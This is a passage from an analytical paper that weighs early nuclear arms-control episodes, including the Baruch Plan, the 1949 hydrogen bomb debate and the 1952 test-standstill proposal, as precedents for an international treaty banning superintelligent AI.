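SALT is an awkward precedent for early action, though. The first agreements came in 1972, 26 years after Baruch's speech, and by then both sides had large arsenals. A treaty that has to wait for trust may arrive after the technology it was supposed to prevent. ControlAI's suggested measures are also quite unlike those that made SALT work. Satellite images let each side count the other's missile silos without revealing how to build a missile, whereas a shared code repository may give a rival exactly what it lacks. Outside audits are closer to the on-site inspections that the parties to SALT managed to avoid.

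The essay also describes giving up sovereignty in arms control as "largely symbolic", but in 1946 the Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb project and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had the bomb.

### International monopoly as one option among several

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, revive the 1946 design without campaigning for it. They ask which kinds of agreement could govern AI in states' military sectors, where national safety standards tend to have exemptions, and find four possibilities:

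- a club of major powers that stops the technology from spreading, agrees on how to use it and shares the benefits with everyone else, which they call NPT+ after the Non-Proliferation Treaty
- limits on AI development that all countries accept and can verify
- an international monopoly, in which a single organisation controls the most advanced AI
- the dominance of one country with an unassailable lead, which the United States might have tried to achieve while it alone had the bomb

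Emery-Xu and colleagues consider NPT+ the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent. Major powers tend to like non-proliferation because it protects their privileges. It also gives them less reason to cheat, since the tenth country to get a weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first. But non-proliferation would not be enough if the leading countries always had something to gain by building a more dangerous system. In that case, development itself would have to be limited, and they find no clear case of major powers doing this for an important military technology that had no ready substitute.

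One argument for an international AI monopoly is that it would need less invasive monitoring than verified limits, though it might reduce national sovereignty. If national AI projects were banned, inspectors would only have to find out whether any existed, rather than check what each one was doing. The Acheson–Lilienthal board had a similar reason for wanting an international authority to own uranium mines.

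But this advantage comes only after the monopoly is in place. To set one up for AI, an organisation would first have to take over the chips and models that companies and governments already have. It might be able to collect the chips, but it could never be certain that nobody had kept a copy of a model. The paper acknowledges that major powers would also worry that a rival might cheat or capture the organisation. It concludes that it is too soon to tell which kind of agreement is most feasible.

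This paper's argument needs only the most modest of the three claims, that serious people once preferred an international monopoly and the option is therefore worth examining again. Conceding that nobody has ever made such a monopoly work for a weapon of this importance would not weaken the argument.

### Advocates who cite a success

Other supporters of an AI treaty do not cite the Baruch Plan. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump to negotiate with Xi on a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reported the appeal on 14 September, and Sanders (2026) repeated it online six days later, calling such a treaty "the deal of the century". Sanders cited as precedent the nuclear arms agreement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated in the 1980s.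 On 23 September lawmakers introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

Sanders must mean the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It is much better evidence than the Baruch Plan that bitter rivals can reach a deal, because the United States and the Soviet Union did reach one and destroyed the missiles. Sanders therefore does not need to argue about what Stalin might have accepted. But the treaty came nearly four decades after the first Soviet bomb and covered weapons that both sides could count, and each side kept thousands of other warheads that could do much the same job. This fits the pattern Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, in which great powers give up a weapon when they have a substitute. A ban on superintelligence would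 require them to give up something they do not yet have and for which they may see no substitute.

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, has also argued from successes. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), published in June, does not mention the Baruch Plan or any other control proposal of the 1940s. It calls for a "trust but verify" arrangement like those for nuclear weapons. Miotti writes that sceptics once thought there was too little appetite for cooperation on nuclear non-proliferation, yet nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. In an earlier article, *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), Miotti cited the hole in the ozone layer as a threat that the world quickly stopped. A third piece, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published in TIME in September, urged governments not to wait for "another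 warning shot".

The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that non-proliferation works. Nuclear weapons had already gone unused in war for 23 years when states agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and non-proliferation was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb, not to stop those that had it from using it. The June essay is stronger on verification. Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to track the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. This is closer to how SALT was verified than anything in ControlAI's own essay on the subject, although satellite images show the size of a data centre and not which models its chips are training.

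Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, is less confident about the nuclear record. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Browne attributes the avoidance of nuclear disaster to a mixture of statecraft, luck and narrow margins. Browne's example from the 1940s is scientific rather than diplomatic. Before the first test, some scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found it extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that leading AI scientists are now reporting the opposite, since they see no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people. This argument depends on the scientists being right about AI, not on any of the three claims about early nuclear control.

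Successful weapons treaties can also serve as technical precedents. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as some precedent for verifying compliance. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to head the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, make a similar argument in their TIME article *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). Its premise is that governments have managed global risks before, including nuclear weapons and infectious diseases.

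### What a failed plan can do for a campaign

Naming a campaign after the Baruch Plan can make sense even though the plan failed, because in it a leading power proposed to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. The successful agreements of the 1970s and 1980s include no such offer, since both superpowers already had the weapons. CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* calls the American proposal "unprecedented and noble" and urges today's governments to be as wise in trying to control the most harmful military uses of AI.

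This story flatters Americans, so it is probably useful in Washington, but Chinese officials may see it differently. The United States offered to give up its bombs only after everyone else had accepted controls, and Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". A Chinese official who knows this history could reasonably ask whether an American-led AI treaty would also leave American companies ahead until the last stage. The coalition's campaign assumes that Trump needs persuading more than Xi, who has repeatedly called for global governance of AI. But Soviet diplomats also favoured international control in general before rejecting the specific terms they were offered.

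A campaign can also borrow the plan's design, though parts of it are outdated. The Atomic Development Authority depended on uranium being rare. Summerscales explains that by the 1950s prospectors had found far more of it than experts expected, so controlling the mines was no longer workable. The IAEA regulates and inspects but does not own the world's uranium. Proposals to control AI through chips depend on a similar bottleneck. Miotti points out that almost all the most advanced chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, which depends on machines from a single Dutch company. But he warns that better algorithms and more efficient hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

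The requirement that the authority lead the world in research is even harder to transfer. Inspectors who understand the technology are valuable in any agreement, but an international laboratory at the frontier of AI would be developing the capabilities that people like Miotti want to prohibit. Guerreschi's 2024 proposal has this problem. Its shared laboratory would mainly work on AI that people can control, but it would also have a large programme on "safe and beneficial superintelligence", in case it had to build one before somebody else did. The laboratory would therefore be competing in the race it was meant to end. The later appeal, by contrast, calls for a treaty that reliably prevents superintelligence.

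Finally, advocates cite the plan as a warning, but they disagree about which mistake to avoid. Guerreschi argued in 2024 that the mistake was letting individual countries veto the treaty. ControlAI thinks the plan asked governments to surrender too much sovereignty at once. Boudreaux and colleagues, like some other scholars in Hatz's review, blame its one-sided terms. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

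These diagnoses lead to incompatible advice. Taking away vetoes requires governments to give up more sovereignty, which ControlAI says they resist. Waiting until rivals are equally vulnerable means giving up on a preventive treaty. To choose among these diagnoses, a campaign would need to know why Moscow refused.

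## Whether the Baruch Plan could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe think that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced a working agreement, and that only radically different historical circumstances might have done so. The popular account of 1946 instead puts much of the blame on Baruch. The Nuclear Museum, introducing Acheson's 1946 letter in the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, calls the report an opportunity to avoid a nuclear arms race, then says that Baruch amended the terms and the Soviet Union rejected the modified plan. If the amendments caused the rejection, a better draft might have saved the plan.

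### How Zaidi and Dafoe reached their verdict

Zaidi and Dafoe worked mostly from books and articles by historians and some primary documents. They relied most on *The Winning Weapon*, Gregg Herken's history of American atomic policy, so they can describe the arguments inside the American government in detail. They had less material on the Soviet side and treat Soviet atomic policy as the will of one man. Because they have only one case, they pay more attention to what people believed and how they made decisions than to the final vote.

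Zaidi and Dafoe sort the obstacles into strategic problems that any deal would have faced, weak support in both countries, and confused policymaking. Quarrels over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran made all of these worse. They write that the strategic problems helped to cause both the confusion and the lack of support, so calling the failure "overdetermined", as they do, does not have to mean that each obstacle would have been enough by itself. Solving the strategic problems might have removed several obstacles at once, while replacing Baruch with a better negotiator would have removed only one of the smaller ones.

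### Who had to go first

International control could not take effect in a day, so the parties had to agree on the order in which they would disclose information, accept inspectors and give up weapons, a problem called staging. Any order favours somebody, because a government that has already received what it wanted can stop before doing its own part.

American officials proposed several sequences of steps. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, proposed starting with basic science, then moving to inspections and the exchange of practical knowledge, and finally converting the American bombs to peaceful uses. The State Department's version, which Byrnes took to Moscow a month later, allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also left the bombs until last and did not specify when the United States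 would stop making new ones. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, during which the United States would reveal nothing comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could have learned about the Soviet programme and then abandoned the process with little loss.

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected to the Baruch Plan in a letter to Truman dated 23 July 1946, which Zaidi and Dafoe quote. He wrote that Moscow had only two bargaining advantages: Americans did not know how far its atomic research had progressed or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe. Yet it was asking Moscow to reveal both secrets at once, after which Washington would decide whether to continue.

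Elsewhere in the letter, published in abridged form as *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946), he asked how Americans would feel if Russia alone had the bomb and also had air bases within a thousand miles of their coast. He wanted a treaty with "a definite sequence of events", presumably so that neither side could stop whenever it liked. The letter became public on 18 September, and Truman demanded Wallace's resignation two days later. According to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch told the press that Wallace's account of the plan was "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance had created the impasse.

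Wallace was right that Moscow's secrecy about its atomic research and uranium was valuable, since it hid a bomb programme that succeeded three years later. But Washington could not let Moscow keep these secrets, because an authority that did not know where the Soviet uranium was could never be sure that it controlled all of it. A better timetable would not have made the exchange even, either. Moscow could not take back the location of a secret plant once it had revealed it, whereas the United States could dismantle its bombs and still know how to build more.

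Even Wallace did not expect fairer terms to bring quick agreement. A contemporary press report, *Wallace Again* (Papers Past newspaper archive), says he wanted Washington to seek an accord even though Moscow might prefer to stall until it had caught up.

An AI treaty that began with a count of chips would raise a similar problem for the country with fewer chips, because its rival would learn exactly how far behind it was. Counting both countries' chips at the same time would at least be fairer than Baruch's survey.

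### Inspectors and the fear of attack

Washington therefore most needed to know the things Moscow most wanted to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of conflict, the transparency–security trade-off, is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. People more often cite the fear of secret cheating, which a government could ease by letting inspectors go wherever they like. But those inspectors would also see things that would help an attacker.

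In their model, one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it. The first state will keep an agreement only if the reward for doing so, weighted by the chance that cheating would come to light, is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the cheating side would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of the work. With made-up values of 0.1 for λ, 10 for S, 30 for G and 0.5 for k, a τ of 0.1 gives 1.9 on the left side and 2.5 on the right, so the agreement fails. If inspectors raise τ to 0.3 and nothing else changes,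 the left side rises to 3.7 and the agreement can hold.

But inspectors thorough enough to raise τ to 0.3 may also learn where the inspected state is weak, and the monitoring state may then break the agreement in order to attack. If no level of inspection is both thorough enough and safe enough, no agreement will work, even though both sides would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft, because factories could easily switch from civil to military production and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were.

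After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office responsible for concealing his weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam's life, and the United States was secretly helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Saddam obstructed the inspectors even though he had already ended the programmes. Washington took this as a sign that he was hiding something.

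In the third period, the Cold War, a 1951 CIA report recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though only inspections could show whether the Soviet Union was complying.

Applying the argument to 1946, Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow like a threat to its existence. Almost every factor in the model was unfavourable. The Soviet Union had a great deal to gain from ending the American monopoly, and American intelligence was too poor to detect a secret programme. Inspectors would have been mapping Soviet plants at a time when only the United States had atomic bombs to drop on them. For security, the Acheson–Lilienthal board wanted to spread the authority's own plants among several countries, so that none would have a great advantage if the system collapsed, but this would not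 have helped against an attacker who already knew where everything was.

The trade-off can become milder. In the early 1980s American negotiators demanded inspections "anytime anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans eventually decided that they could not accept them either. In the second round of talks the Americans proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. These changes led to the 1987 treaty. Negotiators in 1946 had no comparable instrument, and Stalin was much more afraid of inspectors than Gorbachev was.

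For AI, the interwar cases are probably more useful than the nuclear ones. A large data centre is a little like a battleship, because it takes time to build and a rival can see it from above. The work inside it is more like the aircraft industry of the 1930s. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so closely integrated, and often so alike, that verification would expose both military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by requiring distinct hardware. This might help with rules about weapons, but it would do less for a ban on superintelligence, which a company could build for entirely civilian reasons.

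### What Washington and Moscow wanted

Many American officials had little interest in international control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, they thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, since the American army was shrinking. They also believed that their nuclear monopoly gave them power in diplomacy for as long as it lasted. They were not very worried about an arms race because they expected to stay ahead.

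American officials were far too confident that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb soon. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviets had only low-grade uranium and could not exploit it quickly without a "revolution in extraction techniques". In 1948 he wrote in the Saturday Evening Post that comparing Soviet industry with American industry was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile. People in Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the year after Groves's article.

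Support for control was also unreliable. Byrnes adopted a cooperative plan only after he found that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. Baruch and his team wanted control on terms that required no substantial American compromise, and they lost interest when Moscow refused.

Stalin made the decisions on the Soviet side. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway writes that in August 1945 Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, which gave him a reason to have his diplomats present a coherent alternative at the United Nations, whether or not he thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Stalin did not seem to fear an arms race. He thought he could catch up, or compensate for the bomb with larger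 conventional forces.

Holloway's article for the Wilson Center quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was sure Stalin would never have given up the Soviet bomb, and that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up American bombs either. A recollection after so long is not very strong evidence, and Gromyko had an obvious interest in describing his failed negotiations as hopeless. But Soviet spending supports his account. The historian Vladislav Zubok estimates that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one, even though the war had devastated the Soviet Union.

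Stalin could still have been building a bomb as insurance while waiting for a better offer. Gromyko's remark about Truman lends this a little support. If Stalin refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their bombs, he might have agreed had they given them up first. But Gromyko's proposal of June 1946 required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, which no American government would have accepted.

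### The case that Americans spoiled a real chance

Supporters of the missed-opportunity argument can cite many American mistakes described by Herken and by Barton Bernstein, another historian of early atomic policy. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing largely on these two, write that Truman chose Baruch mainly because Congress and conservatives would accept him, gave him the power to make policy, and soon regretted it. They add that Baruch hired friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy. Another historian, Shane Maddock, goes further and argues that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda.

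The dispute over the veto was probably the most avoidable part of the failure. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought Baruch's insistence on removing the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, other countries could act against that power, and even go to war, whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which made it hard for him to compromise.

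Secrecy also hurt the plan's chances. While American diplomats were proposing that an international authority own the world's uranium mines, their government was secretly trying to monopolise high-grade uranium. Full discussion of the mines might have exposed that effort.

Bernstein found that in 1946 scientists put far more effort into winning civilian control of atomic energy at home than into the plan. They might otherwise have looked harder at a basic technical error in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The report proposed that the authority supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but no such fuel is possible. Even if both governments had signed, the authority would have handed out material it wrongly believed to be safe.

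Historians who have studied the Soviet side offer a strong reply. Holloway dates the start of Stalin's crash programme to seven months before Truman appointed Baruch, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused it. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in work that Zaidi and Dafoe cite, treat the Soviet counterproposal as propaganda that Moscow expected no one to accept. It may also have been a way to learn more about the American programme. If so, a more generous American delegation would still have been bargaining with a government that did not really want a deal.

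Zubok's view is less one-sided. He notes that some American policies, such as Truman's cancellation of wartime aid, may have encouraged the Soviet Union to act on its own. He also speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course toward the United States".

The critics of American policy and the historians of Stalin can both be right. The Americans handled the matter badly, but by the summer of 1946 their mistakes probably made no difference. The Soviet evidence is much less informative about 1944, when Stalin knew of the American project but had not yet seen the bomb destroy a city.

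### Five ways it might have gone differently

Zaidi and Dafoe list five changes that might have led to control, and call them distant counterfactuals:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior position in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in 1945.
- The two countries' interests in Europe and Asia conflict less.
- They are equal in both conventional and nuclear power, which makes a symmetrical bargain easier to find.
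- Their leaders are far more concerned about the long-term danger of an arms race.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by a preventive strike or by coercion.

The last of these would have been control by force rather than by agreement. The first has no obvious counterpart today, because neither the United States nor China seems ready to be the junior partner. The American think tank NIPP describes the United States as "publicly committed to winning a race" in AI, and China has put forward its own global governance plan.

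But leaders change, and in a later book Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic politics, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible because it gives rivals reason to hedge or take a calculated risk. Treaty advocates can prepare a draft in advance, since they cannot predict when such an opportunity will come.

It is debatable whether American and Chinese interests conflict less than American and Soviet interests did in 1946. The United States and China trade far more with each other than the United States and the Soviet Union ever did. But they also have a serious dispute over Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made.

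Parity has the clearest counterpart today. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, so any first step would have been unequal. The United States and China both have advanced AI and nuclear weapons. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to give a country a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence. If he is right, a country that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion, and inspections would be less frightening than they were for Stalin. But parity may also make the race more dangerous, as it does in a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz cites.

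Campaigners can do most about the fourth change. Most American policymakers in 1946 were not looking more than about ten years ahead. Many people who want an AI treaty expect the danger to arrive sooner than that, so they are asking leaders for less foresight. But officials in 1946 all knew about Hiroshima, and many of them responded by wanting to stay ahead. Concern about AI will help bring about a treaty only if it makes leaders afraid of winning the race as well as losing it.

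### Fairness as the rival sees it

In a letter released to the public, Truman accepted Baruch's resignation at the beginning of 1947 and called the ten votes for the plan "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought that any international organisation in charge of atomic energy would probably be American in practice.

According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. Their lesson for AI is that a plan that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to the others. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* that building technology regulation is also a way of "claiming leadership in a certain field". A rival may therefore distrust a proposal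 because of who made it, whatever its terms.

The lesson is sound, but it probably explains less of the Soviet refusal than Boudreaux and colleagues suggest. Stalin wanted his own bomb and did not want inspectors, and even a fairer plan would have required him to give way on both. The two sides also disagreed about what was fair. Moscow wanted the United States to give up its bombs before inspections began, while Washington wanted inspections first.

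An AI treaty faces a version of this dilemma. If governments freeze AI development at today's level, whoever is ahead stays ahead. If they let the other side catch up first, the leader gives up its advantage, and more countries will have dangerous systems by the time the limits take effect. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would mean and see a common benefit in restraint.

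### What one failure can show

If better drafting could not have saved the Baruch Plan, avoiding its flaws would not guarantee that an AI treaty would succeed. Campaigners have blamed the veto, the loss of sovereignty and the one-sided terms. These may all be worth avoiding, but probably none alone explains why Moscow refused. The history also does not show that an earlier offer would have worked. Stalin agreed only to a UN commission in response to the plan Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945, and nobody made him an offer before Hiroshima.

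The Baruch Plan's failure gives sceptics of early treaties little support either. If early treaties never work, the plan was certain to fail. If they can work when both sides are willing to bargain, it was still very likely to fail, perhaps with a probability of 95 per cent, because Stalin was not willing to bargain. The failure therefore favours the sceptical view by a ratio of only 1 to 0.95, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

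A wider range of cases is more informative. Coe and Vaynman find that arms control is exceedingly rare, which suggests that an AI treaty would not be easy. But rivals limited battleships between the wars and missiles in the 1980s, and an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible whether relations are tense or good. In the cases that worked, each side could check the other without revealing too much about itself. The prospects for an early AI agreement therefore depend heavily on whether engineers can devise checks on computing that a rival could safely accept, and on whether that rival's leaders have already decided to build the technology whatever anyone offers them, as Stalin had by 1946.

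## The hydrogen bomb debate and the case for stopping before the next step

A ban on testing hydrogen bombs would have needed no foreign inspectors, because a country can detect a large nuclear explosion from far outside its rival's borders. American advisers raised this idea twice before anyone had built the weapon. In October 1949, two physicists suggested something close to it during a debate about whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. In 1952, when the United States had a promising design and a test date, Vannevar Bush and others proposed a test standstill, under which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would carry out the first test.

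### The advisers' report of October 1949

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. The superbomb would use one to heat hydrogen until its nuclei fused. Designers could keep adding hydrogen, so its power had no obvious limit. The physicist Hans Bethe (1950), in *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*, worked out the effects of a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the power, so the blast would destroy almost every building within ten miles, compared with one mile at Hiroshima. The flash could kill people 20 miles away.

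American scientists had studied the hydrogen bomb for seven years without finding a way to make it work. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, called for an effort as large as the one that had produced the first atomic bombs. The AEC asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, a group of leading scientists chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October.

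*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), by the physicist Herbert York, quotes the committee's declassified report at length. The committee recommended making more uranium and plutonium, designing more atomic bombs for the battlefield, and testing a "booster", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient. It also thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a superbomb within five years. But all eight members hoped the world could avoid the superbomb and thought an all-out effort to develop it would be wrong at that time.

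They disagreed about whether the United States should renounce the superbomb unconditionally. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, thought it should, whatever the Soviet Union did. Conant wrote their statement, which warned that the superbomb could become "a weapon of genocide". They hoped that by holding back, the United States could set an example and put some limit on how destructive war would be. If the Soviet Union built a superbomb and used it, they argued, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs.

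The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say publicly that developing it was wrong and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They wrote that even without any system of control, the United States could very probably detect another country's development of the weapon once it reached the testing stage.

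Fermi and Rabi's version gave Stalin a reason to cooperate, whereas under the majority's plan he would have had American restraint without offering anything in return. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes the same split. Oppenheimer and Conant opposed the superbomb even if the Soviets built one, while Fermi reluctantly concluded that the United States would then have to build one too.

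However, the pledge proposed in the minority statement would have covered all development of the weapon, while outsiders could detect only a test. A government could have broken the pledge for years without anyone else knowing until it tested a weapon.

### Truman's decision

Three of the five AEC commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, agreed with the committee that the United States should hold back. Truman then asked for a recommendation from Lilienthal, Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence, and Dean Acheson, who was now secretary of state. Johnson and Lilienthal disagreed so strongly that the group met only twice.

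McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the decision in The New York Review of Books in May 1982. By 19 January 1950, a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already persuaded Truman. It argued that the country could not tolerate a Soviet superbomb without having its own, and that American restraint would not prevent a Soviet one. The three advisers brought Truman their recommendation on 31 January, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

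Acheson had talked to Oppenheimer and Conant and couldn't understand why they expected the Soviet Union to follow an American example. According to Bundy, neither man gave a solid reason for that hope. But there is no evidence that Acheson studied the Fermi–Rabi proposal, which did not depend on example alone. Truman therefore chose between going ahead and holding back unilaterally. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly on the evidence in front of him, but that somebody should have shown him other options.

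Secrecy is part of the reason nobody did. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, was advising on the superbomb without knowing how many atomic bombs the country had. The General Advisory Committee kept its report to itself, and nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to develop their idea. Supporters of the superbomb were busier. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a 5,000-word brief. When newspaper columnists began to write about the issue in January, Truman hurried to decide before the public could debate it.

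According to a New York Review of Books review of his later book, Bundy saw Truman as a president who chose among the options he was given and seldom looked for others. The narrow staff work therefore did more damage than it would have under a president who asked more questions.

### The test standstill of 1952

In early 1951 Edward Teller, the leading advocate of the superbomb, and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way for a small fission explosion to set off a fusion explosion of any size. The United States scheduled a test, code-named Mike, for 1 November 1952. In April 1952 Acheson appointed five consultants on disarmament, including Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and Oppenheimer, who chaired the panel.

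At a meeting on 6 May, Joseph Johnson, one of the consultants, asked whether Washington and Moscow could agree to a general "standstill" in armaments. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan, replied that this was close to impossible because the two sides would have to define categories of weapons and agree on what counted as parity in areas such as training and replacements.

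Later in the meeting Bush made a much narrower suggestion, that the United States tell the Soviet Union it would not test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. Washington would then find out, without inspecting Soviet territory, whether Moscow kept its word. Bush offered this only as an example of a possible test case and said it was not a firm proposal. Dulles similarly suggested that each side might open a single factory to a neutral UN commission, or invite the other to watch its next atomic test.

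John Ferguson, one of Nitze's colleagues, objected to Bush's idea. Since 1946 the United States had insisted that disclosure and verification must come first in any disarmament agreement. If it offered a deal without inspectors, people might conclude that inspectors had never been essential. His objection concerned the offer's effect on American diplomacy, not whether the deal would work. Those at the meeting agreed that officials should consider all three ideas carefully.

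The panel developed Bush's suggestion into a formal paper and submitted it around the beginning of September. The panel argued that a successful American test would show Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible and push them to work harder. It also argued that hydrogen bombs might help the Soviet Union more than the United States. The Western allies had more large cities to lose, and the Soviet Union, with less uranium and plutonium, could get more destruction out of its supply by using it in hydrogen bombs. Since the United States was well ahead in atomic bombs, it could safely wait.

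Nitze's reply was the strongest: the Soviet Union could keep working during a standstill, catch up, and then test when it was ready. He was right that a ban on tests would have allowed a Soviet government to prepare, because it left research free. He also doubted that the United States could always detect violations from outside, and thought that an American superbomb might frighten Moscow into accepting disarmament. That hope resembles the "atomic diplomacy" that had brought Byrnes so little in 1945.

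How much cheating in the laboratory mattered depended on the time between a first test and a usable arsenal. York estimated this at several years in most cases. If the Soviet Union had tested first, the United States would have known at once and could have resumed its own work, with a large stock of atomic bombs to protect it in the meantime. The standstill could therefore have worked despite some cheating. It would have been much riskier if a single successful test had given a country a weapon it could use the next day.

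Bush pressed the case privately with Acheson, who would not try to stop a test with so much technical and political momentum behind it. At a meeting of the National Security Council in October, Acheson and the new secretary of defence, Robert Lovett, dismissed the panel's paper, and Lovett suggested destroying the documents. Truman never saw the paper. Mike exploded on schedule with a force equal to ten million tons of TNT.

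Bush had long worried about this weapon. In September 1944, as Galison and Bernstein describe, he and Conant hoped that the prospect of a hydrogen bomb would persuade Roosevelt and Henry Stimson to consider international control. Like Bohr, they wanted an approach to the Soviet Union during the war but failed to bring one about.

### York's alternative timetables

York asked what the United States would have risked by following the General Advisory Committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have continued its own programme despite American restraint. He then compared the real sequence of tests with two imaginary ones.

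| Version of events | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Most probable alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Worst plausible alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |

The dates depend on a Soviet test of August 1953. The device got part of its energy from fusion and yielded a few hundred kilotons, but it was not a superbomb. In both alternatives, York supposed that the test would have shocked Washington into a crash programme. Mike came nearly three years after Truman's decision of January 1950, and adding the same interval to August 1953 gives April 1956. York thought the Americans would probably have been quicker than that, because they would have had better computers, data from the booster tests and broader political support.

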